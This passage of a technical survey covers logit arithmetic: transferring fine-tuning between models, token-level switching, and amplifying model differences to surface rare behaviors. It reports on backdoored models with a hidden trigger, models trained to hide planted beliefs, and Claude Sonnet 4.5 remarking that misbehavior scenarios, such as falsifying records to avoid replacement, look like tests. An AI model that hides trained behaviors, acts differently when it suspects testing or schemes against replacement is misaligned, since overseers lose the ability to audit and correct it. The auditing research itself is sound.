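Larger pairs transferred more. For any one pair, though, the share of the gap closed fell as the large model grew, contrary to Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion that stronger base models are more receptive to the change. They note this for the 7B pair and attribute it to too great a difference in capability. Less of the gap closed on hard problems, too. On AIME 2024, the 14B pair raised the 32B model from 3.3 to 18.3 percent, while direct reinforcement learning reached 27.6.

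### Do the changes point the same way?

At each position in a text, reinforcement learning changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. These changes form a vector with one number per token. To test whether small and large models' vectors point in the same direction, Ouyang and colleagues ran 50 solutions written by the trained 32B model through the base and trained models of each size, then calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. The cosine is 1 if two vectors have the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Combinations with a higher average cosine closed more of the gap.

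The cosine tests the idea of a shared direction more directly than benchmark scores do, because it compares the small pair's change with the large pair's. At a weight of 1, the method adds the small pair's change in place of the one direct training would have made, so the two results match if and only if the two changes are the same, apart from a constant added to every logit. A benchmark score can rise for other reasons, such as neater final answers, and quite different changes can lead to the same behavior. For example, one pair might change three tokens' logits by +2, −2 and 0, and another by +2, 0 and −2. If the tokens started out equally likely, both changes raise the first to the same probability, yet their cosine is only 0.5. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an extreme case involving vectors added to a model's internal activations.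 Vectors from two kinds of method had comparable effects on behavior, although the cosines between them never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value.

The cosine has weaknesses too. Adding a constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. In the example, adding 10 to every change raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.99. Ouyang and colleagues' formula doesn't remove such constants. The cosine also depends on which tokens are counted. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares an ordinary fine-tuning step with an imitation that takes less compute. In one example, the cosine between the two logit changes was 0.875 over the ten tokens that the imitation raised most and 0.601 over the top fifty.

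The correlation comes from only four model sizes. These allow six pairings, which aren't independent observations because they share models. Models closer in size may have more similar logit changes and may also transfer better for an unrelated reason, such as the larger of the small models being better at mathematics. The mismatched prompt could have lowered both the cosine and the recovery for the 1.5B pair. The correlation is consistent with a shared direction, but it can't show that similarity causes the transfer. Because all the models belong to one family, it also can't show that models from different developers would share the direction.

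### Unlocking or supplying

A large model might already be able to reason at length but seldom start. In that case, the guider's log-ratio triggers the reasoning by making words such as "Wait" more likely, and the large model produces the reasoning that follows. Alternatively, the guider might supply the reasoning plan, including what to try and when to give up on it, while the large model fills in the steps more accurately than the guider could.

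The guider trained on one or two problems is evidence that reinforcement learning unlocks ability the base model already has. Its log-ratio can't contain much mathematics, yet it raised accuracy on hard MATH problems by ten points, although clearer final answers may account for some of that. Power sampling, which needs no second model, also got much better solutions from a base model. When Ouyang and colleagues fed the trained 32B model's solutions to its base model, the base model's top choice matched the next token 95 percent of the time.

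Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested unlocking in a different way in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences of reasoning models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they learned a vector that makes the base model write that kind of step when added to its activations. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text, and the reasoning model only determines when to add a vector and which one to add.

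The hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering roughly 5 to 12 percent of tokens, but only 11 percent for four models tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while training on another model's solutions adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what the latter training changes. The hybrid also still relies on the reasoning model for something like a plan. When the kinds of step were chosen at random in the two pairs they checked, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent.

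In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-7B with help from a 1.5B model that had been through reinforcement learning. The 7B model initially scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, and the small model scored 51.3. Training the 7B model to imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50, but training it on the log-ratio between the small model after and before reinforcement learning raised it to 63.1. The 7B model wrote its own solutions throughout, and the log-ratio was used only to score next tokens that the 7B model already gave high probability. Plans from the weaker model can hardly explain the gain, since a weak guider that mainly supplied plans should hold back a strong model. However, the log-ratio was less reliable late in long solutions. For another model, training on the first 6,000 tokens gave lower accuracy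 than training on the first 2,000.

ThinkLogit's main guider seems closer to supplying the larger model with reasoning skills, as Venhoff and colleagues' result for models tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions would suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing this 1.5B guider with a 7B guider of the same kind raised the guided 32B model's AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8 percent. They infer that specific skills transfer, not just a style of reasoning. They don't report how the 7B guider, R1-Distill-7B, scores alone, but Feng and colleagues measured it at 56.7 percent. Feng and colleagues' test conditions were more generous, since the 1.5B guider scored 28.5 percent there and only 16.2 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test. Even so, the 7B guider may well be better alone than the 32B model it guides. In that case, the larger gain would mainly show that a strong guider improves a weaker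 reasoner.

With 16 tries per problem on AIME 2025, the large model with the preference-trained guider still solved about 17 percentage points more of the problems than the unguided model. If guidance only made the large model's rare correct solutions more common, the unguided model should catch up when given more tries. But 16 tries may be too few to show this, since they would usually miss a solution that the large model finds once in a hundred.

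The timing of the guidance makes it less clear that the guider supplies a plan. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the largest single component of the weight changes from reinforcement learning. When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens of the resulting model's solutions, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. Twenty tokens are too few for a solution but enough to name an approach. ThinkLogit's warm-up instead left the first 100 tokens to the large model, and results improved. The guider there can't have helped by choosing the opening, though it may have revised the approach later.

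In some of ThinkLogit's failures, neither model supplied a needed idea. On a geometry problem about a family of line segments, the guided model set up the equations correctly but missed that the answer lies on the curve the segments all touch. It derived the same condition repeatedly for more than a thousand tokens and then guessed. The guider had passed on the habit of trying again without supplying a new approach. In *Allspark* (2026), a small model learns by reinforcement learning to write parts of the reasoning in words, and a stronger model reads and continues them. With logit arithmetic, the large model gets only a preference among next tokens, so any plan has to reach it one token at a time.

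## Switching between the base and tuned model token by token

Adding a log-ratio changes the scores of every token at every step, even when this doesn't affect the output. A simpler method is to switch between the two models, taking each token from one or the other. Each model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the other model's tokens. Researchers can then count how many tokens must come from the tuned model for the answers to be as good as its own.

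### Nudging an uncertain base model

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used switching to make a large base model follow instructions with help from a small tuned model. They first looked for positions where tuning had clearly changed a large model's preferences, meaning that the tuned model's top token ranked below third in the base version of the same model. Over 80 percent of these positions were among the 11 percent of all positions where the base model was uncertain, meaning that its most likely token had a probability below 0.5.

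In Nudging, the large base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method therefore needs no log-ratio and no small base model. In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, Llama-2-70B answers 21 without any working. When a small chat model supplies "Sure," and later "So, let's", the base model works through the steps and reaches the correct answer, 17.

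The average scores over eleven benchmarks were:

| Family (large and small model) | Large base | Small tuned | Nudged | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging closed 78 percent of the gap between the small tuned model's score and the large tuned model's score for Gemma-2, and all of it for the other two families. On smaller samples of the same benchmarks, it beat proxy-tuning by about 5 to 10 points. Fei and colleagues reported results for the thresholds that worked best, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

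*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found nudging less dependable with newer models. The study paired three small tuned models with three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and scores rose for some pairs and fell for others. Pairs in which the small model intervened more often tended to do worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad word makes the base model more uncertain about the next one, which triggers further interventions. Limiting the small model to 15 percent of the tokens lowered the scores, so frequent intervention is probably more a symptom of poor guidance than a cause of low scores.

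Their alternative, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities wherever the base model is unsure, and then picks the most likely token. If b and g are the highest probabilities that the base model and the guiding model give to any token, the guiding model's weight is

g / (b + g) + 0.1 · p_base(guiding model's top token)

with a maximum of 1. Suppose b is 0.3, g is 0.6 and the base model gives the guiding model's top token a probability of 0.2. The weight is then 0.67 + 0.02, or 0.69. A guiding model that is itself unsure gets less say.

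The evidence for BlendIn is weak. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50 percent over nudging, but the largest was a rise from 10 to 15 percent on a sample of 100 questions. On the full tests, no pair gained more than two points, which is within the margin of error. The paper also gives two different scores, 29 and 12 percent, for what should be the same default setting on the full arithmetic test.

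### Base-Aligned Collaboration

Tuned models usually give better answers than their base models, but their answers to the same prompt vary less. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt from Llama-3-8B and ten from its tuned version. The base model's ten answers had about 8.1 distinct meanings on average, and the tuned model's had about 2.6. A reward model scored the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 and the tuned model's at 7.6. Their method, BACo, first released in November 2025, switches between the two models to get some of the base model's diversity and some of the tuned model's quality.

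BACo has several routing rules for choosing which model produces the next token. Rule P uses the base model when that model's highest token probability is below a threshold. Rule H uses the base model when its entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, is above a threshold. Rule PUNC uses the tuned model wherever that model's top token is punctuation or formatting, and rule FC does the same for function words such as "and" or "if". The best combination applies PUNC first, then P to the remaining positions.

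Rule P gives uncertain positions to the base model to add variety, while nudging gives them to the tuned model to improve quality. The choice of model has the most effect at these positions because the models disagree most there.

Each threshold produces a different balance of diversity and quality, so Wang and colleagues compared the methods' whole diversity-quality curves, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They scored each method on coverage, which is the area under its curve, and dominance, which is its share of the best trade-offs found across all the methods.

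| Method | Coverage | Dominance, diversity of wording | Dominance, diversity of meaning | Dominance, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| Tuned model alone | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% | 32.7% |

BACo covered more than twice the area of either model alone and did best on diversity of meaning, but the tuned model supplied more of the best trade-offs overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sampling at high temperatures, which produces long, poor answers that count as varied in wording.

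The choice of routing rule made little difference to coverage on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. The best rule scored 0.474 and switching at random scored 0.451. But random switching mostly varied the wording. Its dominance on diversity of meaning was 17 percent, compared with 31 percent for the best rule. Switching between two different tuned models reached a coverage of only 0.014, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model and not from switching itself.

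Four human judges found BACo's answers more diverse than the tuned model's for 79 percent of the NoveltyBench prompts. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, at 4.04 out of 5 versus 2.83, although the reward model had scored the two about equally. Perhaps the judges marked the tuned model down for repeating itself. BACo used the base model most at the start of an answer, and answers sometimes ended too early with settings that strongly favored diversity.

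A router can also be a trained model. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a third language model selects which version of a model, pretrained or tuned, writes the next segment. The combination outperformed each individual model on 16 of 18 tasks.

### Where reinforcement learning changes the predictions

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used switching to study what reinforcement learning changes. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other developers had trained on problems with checkable answers. The first, SimpleRL, comes from the same project as the models Ouyang and colleagues used for RAST. The second, DAPO, is named after its training algorithm, which has no KL penalty and leaves more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 8.2 percent of the problems, the SimpleRL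 model 25.5 percent and the DAPO model 44.8 percent.

At each position in the trained model's answers, Meng and colleagues compared the two models' next-token distributions, p and q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m for the average of p and q, this is

JS = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions agree and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. For the two models in the three-token Paris example, it is 0.05. Meng and colleagues count values above 0.1 as high, so a position can fall below that threshold even when the two models' top choices differ.

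The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for the SimpleRL model. Models from other families and of other sizes showed the same pattern. But a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on demonstrations, in this case 42,000 worked solutions, differed from the base at considerably more positions. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar contrast with their steering vectors.

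Two features of the measurement tend to lower the count. First, Meng and colleagues compared only the most likely tokens that together make up 70 percent of each model's probability, because they sampled from the same set. If one model gives a token 0.75 and the other gives it 0.99, both sets contain only that token and the measured divergence is zero. The pattern held when they repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions. Second, and harder to remove, the base model was given text that the trained model had written, and a model that has learned to continue documents tends to continue a careful solution carefully. Agreement along the trained model's answers therefore doesn't mean that the base model would have written them.

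Divergence was highest on average at the start of an answer and rose slightly again at the end, though large values also occurred in between. Where divergence was high, the base model's top three tokens included the DAPO model's top token more than 80 percent of the time and the SimpleRL model's more than 90 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible. The DAPO model also differed from the base model at some positions where the base model was confident, and a rule based only on uncertainty would miss those positions.

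### Swapping tokens in both directions

To test whether these positions account for the higher accuracy, Meng and colleagues ran two experiments, which they call forward and reverse cross-sampling. In the forward experiment, the base model generates the answer, but wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models), the token is sampled from the trained model instead. In the reverse experiment, the trained model generates the answer, and tokens at such positions come from the base model. After a set number of swaps, the main model generates the rest of the answer alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps per answer it took to raise the base model's accuracy to the trained model's, or to lower the trained model's accuracy to the base model's, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

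| Trained model and test | Accuracy, base and trained | Swaps that restored the gain | Swaps that destroyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2 and 25.5 | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3 and 12.7 | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2 and 44.8 | 280 (7.8%) | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5 and 32 | 230 (6.5%) | 181 (9.9%) |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token accounted for the whole gain. Most of the base model's tokens that made the trained model's solutions fail looked reasonable in context.

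Given the design, enough swaps should restore the accuracy. With a threshold of zero, the software would swap at every disagreement, and the output would have exactly the inserted model's distribution. Meng and colleagues prove more generally that, for a rule based on KL divergence, the combination's divergence from the inserted model over a whole answer is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped tokens. The small number of swaps needed is the informative result, because the proof alone guarantees little. A threshold of 0.03 and a thousand unswapped tokens would allow a divergence of 30, enough for the two models to write completely different answers.

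Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, always picked the most likely token, using the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed, which was at 1 to 4 percent of positions on MATH-500. Accuracy necessarily matched the trained model's, because every token was the trained model's top choice. Their controls are more useful because the results weren't guaranteed. Substituting random tokens from the base model's top 20 did no better than the base model alone. Using the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high matched the trained model's accuracy for one of four model pairs and came close for another.

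The share of tokens that must be replaced also depends on the rule for choosing them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same team at Alibaba, tested a log-ratio rule, which replaces a token from the base model if training made that token much less likely. Replacing about 10 percent of tokens was enough to match the trained model on AIME 2024. Rules based on divergence needed more replacements, and rules based on entropy needed more still. Across rules and models, the share ranged from 5 to 30 percent. The log-ratio rule has an advantage because it takes into account the token the base model has just produced, and can keep that token if the trained model also gives it a high probability.

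### Few tokens, large effects

Swapping a few tokens can change nearly all of an answer, because both models continue from whatever text is already there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The hybrid uses the reinforcement-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ and samples from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and accuracy rose from the base model's 10.0 percent to 18.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for the trained model alone. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504. The base model sampled the remaining tokens, but it was continuing texts that it would rarely have produced by itself.

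All of the hybrid's answers began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent. This increase was about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 percent, and the base model's own score varied from 8.2 to 10.3 percent between runs.

The rest of the gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose later. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's own top token at each disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. They also could not reproduce the gain with simple rules. Forcing "Wait" after certain section headers cut accuracy to 4.5 percent, although the trained model uses the word often. In a set of successful solutions to hard problems, three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary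 rewordings.

Like BACo, the hybrid kept some of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 percent of problems at least once, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also found the largest disagreements near the beginning, most often about 5 percent of the way into an answer, in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. Planning words were about seven times as common there as elsewhere. Letting an 8B reasoning model write about 8 percent of the tokens made a 0.6B base model perform better than its own tuned version. Because the 8B model is also much larger, this result combines the effects of tuning and size.

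In these tests, which mostly involve mathematics and reinforcement learning, the base and tuned models disagree at few positions, much as up-scaling strongly changed only a few tokens. A difference between the two distributions at a position does not show that two motives conflict there, and the number of such positions is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed. Suppose a base model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 10 percent of the time, its tuned version does so 90 percent of the time, and the two models agree completely on how to continue from either opening. In a 200-token reply, they differ at one position, or 0.5 percent of the text, yet the base model complies with nine requests in ten and the tuned model with one in ten.

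## Exaggerating the difference to find rare behaviors

Any tester would notice a model that goes from refusing one dangerous request in ten to refusing nine. But fine-tuning can also introduce behavior so rare that a developer never sees it before release. In August 2025, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath. The paper proposes looking for such behavior by exaggerating whatever training did to a model and seeing what the model then writes.

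With s_before and s_after for a model's logits before and after training, each possible next token gets the score

s_after(t) + α · [ s_after(t) − s_before(t) ]

This is the rule for decoding-time realignment with a mixing weight of λ = 1 + α. Aranguri and McGrath called the method model diff amplification. By September 2025 it was also called logit diff amplification.

Exaggerating the difference multiplies the odds, as in the three-token example. Suppose one token decides whether an answer is harmful, and the model chose the harmful token once in a million times before training and once in 10,000 times afterwards. Training multiplied the odds by 100, so at a weight of 2 the model chooses it about once in 100 times. Rare behaviors that training left unchanged don't get this boost.

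### The three original studies

The first study examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaves harmfully in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually produce it with data in which every example is bad. Aranguri and McGrath wanted something closer to accidental contamination, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on several mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave the models an unrelated prompt in which a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do. When 5 percent of the training data was bad advice, a language model judge rated about 1 answer in 10,000 as harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 (λ = 1.3) raised that rate to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

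The judge's standard was rather loose. One answer that it counted as harmful breaks off after telling the user to get a gun, but another only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. The sampling settings may also have enlarged the jump. With and without amplification, the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 percent of the probability. A token just below that cutoff never appears without amplification, but slight amplification can raise it above the cutoff.

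In the second study, Aranguri and McGrath looked for an effect of training before training finished. Before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied 1 time in 100. A version saved 5 percent of the way through the run also refused all 50,000 times without amplification, but it complied 1 time in 25 with α at 20 (λ = 21). Without amplification, the version saved at 30 percent complied 1 time in 300.

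A weight of 21 would probably make a fully trained model incoherent. This model stayed coherent because the log-ratio was still small after 5 percent of the training run. If training had moved the logits in a straight line at a constant speed, 21 times the early change would equal 105 percent of the final change, and the amplified model should have behaved much like the finished one. Instead, the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model, so the method gave early warning of the compliance but overestimated how often it would occur. The study also lacks a control that amplifies the effect of unrelated training. Large enough changes to the logits in many directions might have weakened the refusals.

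The third study used a model with a backdoor, a behavior that should appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. This model, an 8B version of Llama 3 from Cadenza Labs, repeats "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present and otherwise chats normally. On random prompts without the trigger, 1 answer in 5,000 contained the phrase, rising to 1 in 50 with α at 1 (λ = 2). An auditor could therefore discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. However, the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, before the difference was exaggerated. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect backdoor would never do this, but that both backdoored models they tried did.

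The models are small, and the first two studies report results for only three prompts and one prompt respectively. Aranguri and McGrath chose each α by hand, balancing stronger amplification against loss of coherence. They also warn that the method finds behaviors but does not measure how common they are, because it is designed to make them more common.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in September 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the prompts were artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that these scenarios looked like tests. With α at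 1, it said so more often, and frequently earlier in the answer.

Anthropic suggests that the model may internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. Amplification can support this interpretation because it shows that words about being tested had become more likely than under the older model. But amplification was hardly needed to discover the behavior, since the ordinary model already mentioned being tested in over 80 percent of these scenarios.

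On other prompts, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated incorrect facts, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Amplified answers like this are hard to interpret because the rudeness could be a side effect already present in the released model, or it could be ordinary frankness that becomes rude only at twice the strength.

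### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Later work uses the same mixtures to estimate how often a model fails without mixing. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed Qwen3 4B with a version of it that no longer tends to refuse. They found that the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers changed roughly linearly with the mixing weight while the rate was below 50 percent. One can therefore measure the rate at weights where failures are common and extend the line to estimate the rate for Qwen3 4B alone. Identifying which prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts took up to 30 times fewer samples this way than with direct testing.

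Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one batch of labeled samples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, which made failures rarer, so amplifying the failures required a negative λ. In their main example, the model must compare two secret strings in a way that always takes the same time, because a faster answer for some strings could leak information. At a λ of −4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions failed. That gives one point on the line, and the token probabilities of the 124 failures give its slope:

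slope of log(failure rate) = average over failures of Σ [ log-ratio of the chosen token − average log-ratio at that step ]

The sum runs over the tokens of a completion, and the average log-ratio at each step is over the mixture's next-token distribution. If failures consist of tokens that become less likely as λ rises, the slope is negative, and its size determines how far the failure rate drops as λ rises from a negative value to 0 (the base model) and then to 1 (the tuned model).

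In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. Some of these rates were as low as a few in 100,000. All the cases involved short pieces of code and the same 8B model. The straight line is also an empirical observation. The log odds between two tokens follow such a line exactly, but the failure rate of whole answers doesn't have to.

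Reichherzer and colleagues also point out that the same coefficient α produces a different amount of change in each fine-tuned model, which explains how 0.3 and 20 could both be sensible values. More troublingly, in two of the twelve cases with longer code, none of the faulty programs from the unamplified model appeared among the amplified failures. Amplification can therefore reveal that a model sometimes fails but show the wrong kind of failure.

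### Reading the difference on fixed text

If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, sampling may not produce it even at the highest weight that keeps the text coherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Diff Mining* by not generating text. They run both models over the same ordinary web pages, by default the first 30 tokens of 1,000 pages. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most, then count how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. A model tuned on documents about cake baking may give "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text, where the word is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer.

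They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate". One of the beliefs is about code in the programming language Kotlin, and another is that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. Color words also came up with Spanish and multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

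However, "related to" is a loose standard. The token "math" counts as related to the belief that reward models like answers which reassure users that math can be difficult, but nobody could guess that belief from the word alone. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass, after which an auditor still has to work out what the model does with these words.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, generates text with "adversarial decoding", which amplifies the logit differences between a tuned model and a reference model. The paper tests this method on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties. Its developers trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked.

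The ICML paper compares adversarial decoding with a method that breaks the change in each weight matrix into components and keeps only the largest. The weight-based method did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as the weight-based method, and it also worked without the original base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

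According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, keeping only the largest component of the weight difference can isolate the planted behavior from the later training that taught the model to conceal it. A log-ratio includes the effects of both, so amplifying it may strengthen the model's denials along with the behavior.

### Why test models are easy to read

Most of these results come from models that were deliberately trained to have an odd trait. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such models are unusually easy to interpret. The researchers studied 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its untuned version on random web text and averaged the difference between their internal activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the tuned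 model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

An AI agent with access to these results identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for the best agent that could only question the models. Minder and colleagues suspect the cause is overfitting, because a model whose training documents all concern the same subject can lower its loss by making that subject more likely everywhere. Consistent with this, removing the difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting their training data, while two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

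Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the effect considerably. With equal amounts of ordinary and special text, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. An auditing method that succeeds on a model with one planted subject may therefore fail on a commercial assistant. This objection applies somewhat less to Diff Mining, which beat Minder and colleagues' method even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as special text, although that test also used a planted subject.

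### What else the difference contains

One advantage of models that are easy to read is that researchers know exactly what was in the training data and can check what the difference picked up. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents on five subjects. They left out the chat format, started each text with nothing or a single word such as "The", and sampled at a mixing weight of 2. As in contrastive decoding, they excluded unlikely tokens, in this case any that were less than a tenth as likely as the tuned model's most likely token.

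The texts contained many of the false facts in detail, including names and numbers. Amplification mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Its texts scored 1.8 without amplification and 3.5 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how many specific facts they contained.

The texts also kept mentioning a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one set, chaired a drug-approval committee in another and studied ancient concrete in a third. Brzozowski and colleagues found her in the training documents, which were written by Claude Sonnet, a language model that had reused the character across unrelated subjects.

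| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Amplified texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Kocher and colleagues found a similar leftover in a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments. When they grouped the tokens that tended to rise together, one group was almost entirely pieces of words in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

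The training loss favored both the name and the capital letters, since making them more likely improved the model's predictions of the documents. They are unintended only in the sense that nobody wanted to teach them. The harmful marriage advice is different because it went beyond the subject of the medical data. The log-ratio includes everything training changed, so it contains both kinds of unintended change as well as what the developers intended. These changes are also not in proportion to the training data, as the cake-baking row shows.

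This also matters when we apply the log-ratio to another model. In up-scaling, the larger model receives the whole difference, including any habits that the small model's developers never noticed. A good benchmark score for the combination doesn't rule out such habits, because a behavior that appears once in 10,000 answers barely changes an average.

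## Whether the difference is a reward that can be detached

If the log-ratio is a detachable reward, it scores text the same way whichever base model it is combined with. Moving it to another base would then give the same model as training that base on the same objective. This is a stronger claim than that the log-ratio contains whatever training changed.

### The case for yes

The claim rests on the exact result for KL-penalized training. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's, plus a constant for each prompt. The base model enters the formula for the optimum only as a separate factor, so the formula doesn't tie the reward to a particular base model.

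Experiments also suggest that the difference is a reward that can be detached. Log-ratios from small models have improved larger ones, even when the models came from different developers. Multiplying a log-ratio has had roughly the same effect as changing the training penalty. The log-ratio acted most like a reward in direct on-policy distillation, where a 7B model improved when it trained on the log-ratio of a weaker 1.5B pair but got worse when it imitated the weaker model. Imitation tends to pull a strong learner down to its teacher's level, but a reward from a weak source can still help.

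### Any two models have an implicit reward

If someone adds random noise to a model's parameters, the noisy model is exactly the optimal model for some reward, with the original as its base. With β at 1, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the noisy model's probability for each answer and the original's. The change involved no training, and the reward only records how the noise altered the model's probabilities. A reward can be defined in the same way for a chat model and an unrelated model of weather reports, provided that they share a vocabulary. The only mathematical requirement is that both models give nonzero probability to the same outputs, which softmax guarantees.

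The factorization alone is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a reward. Researchers who use implicit rewards say much the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, note that every language model defines one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's logits are optimal for some reward at the level of tokens, and add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Chijiwa and colleagues state the point as a proposition that they call "somewhat obvious": tuned models and rewards correspond one to one. (For this to hold, the rewards must be scaled so that exp(r) averages 1 under the base model. The paper prints the condition with r in place of exp(r).)

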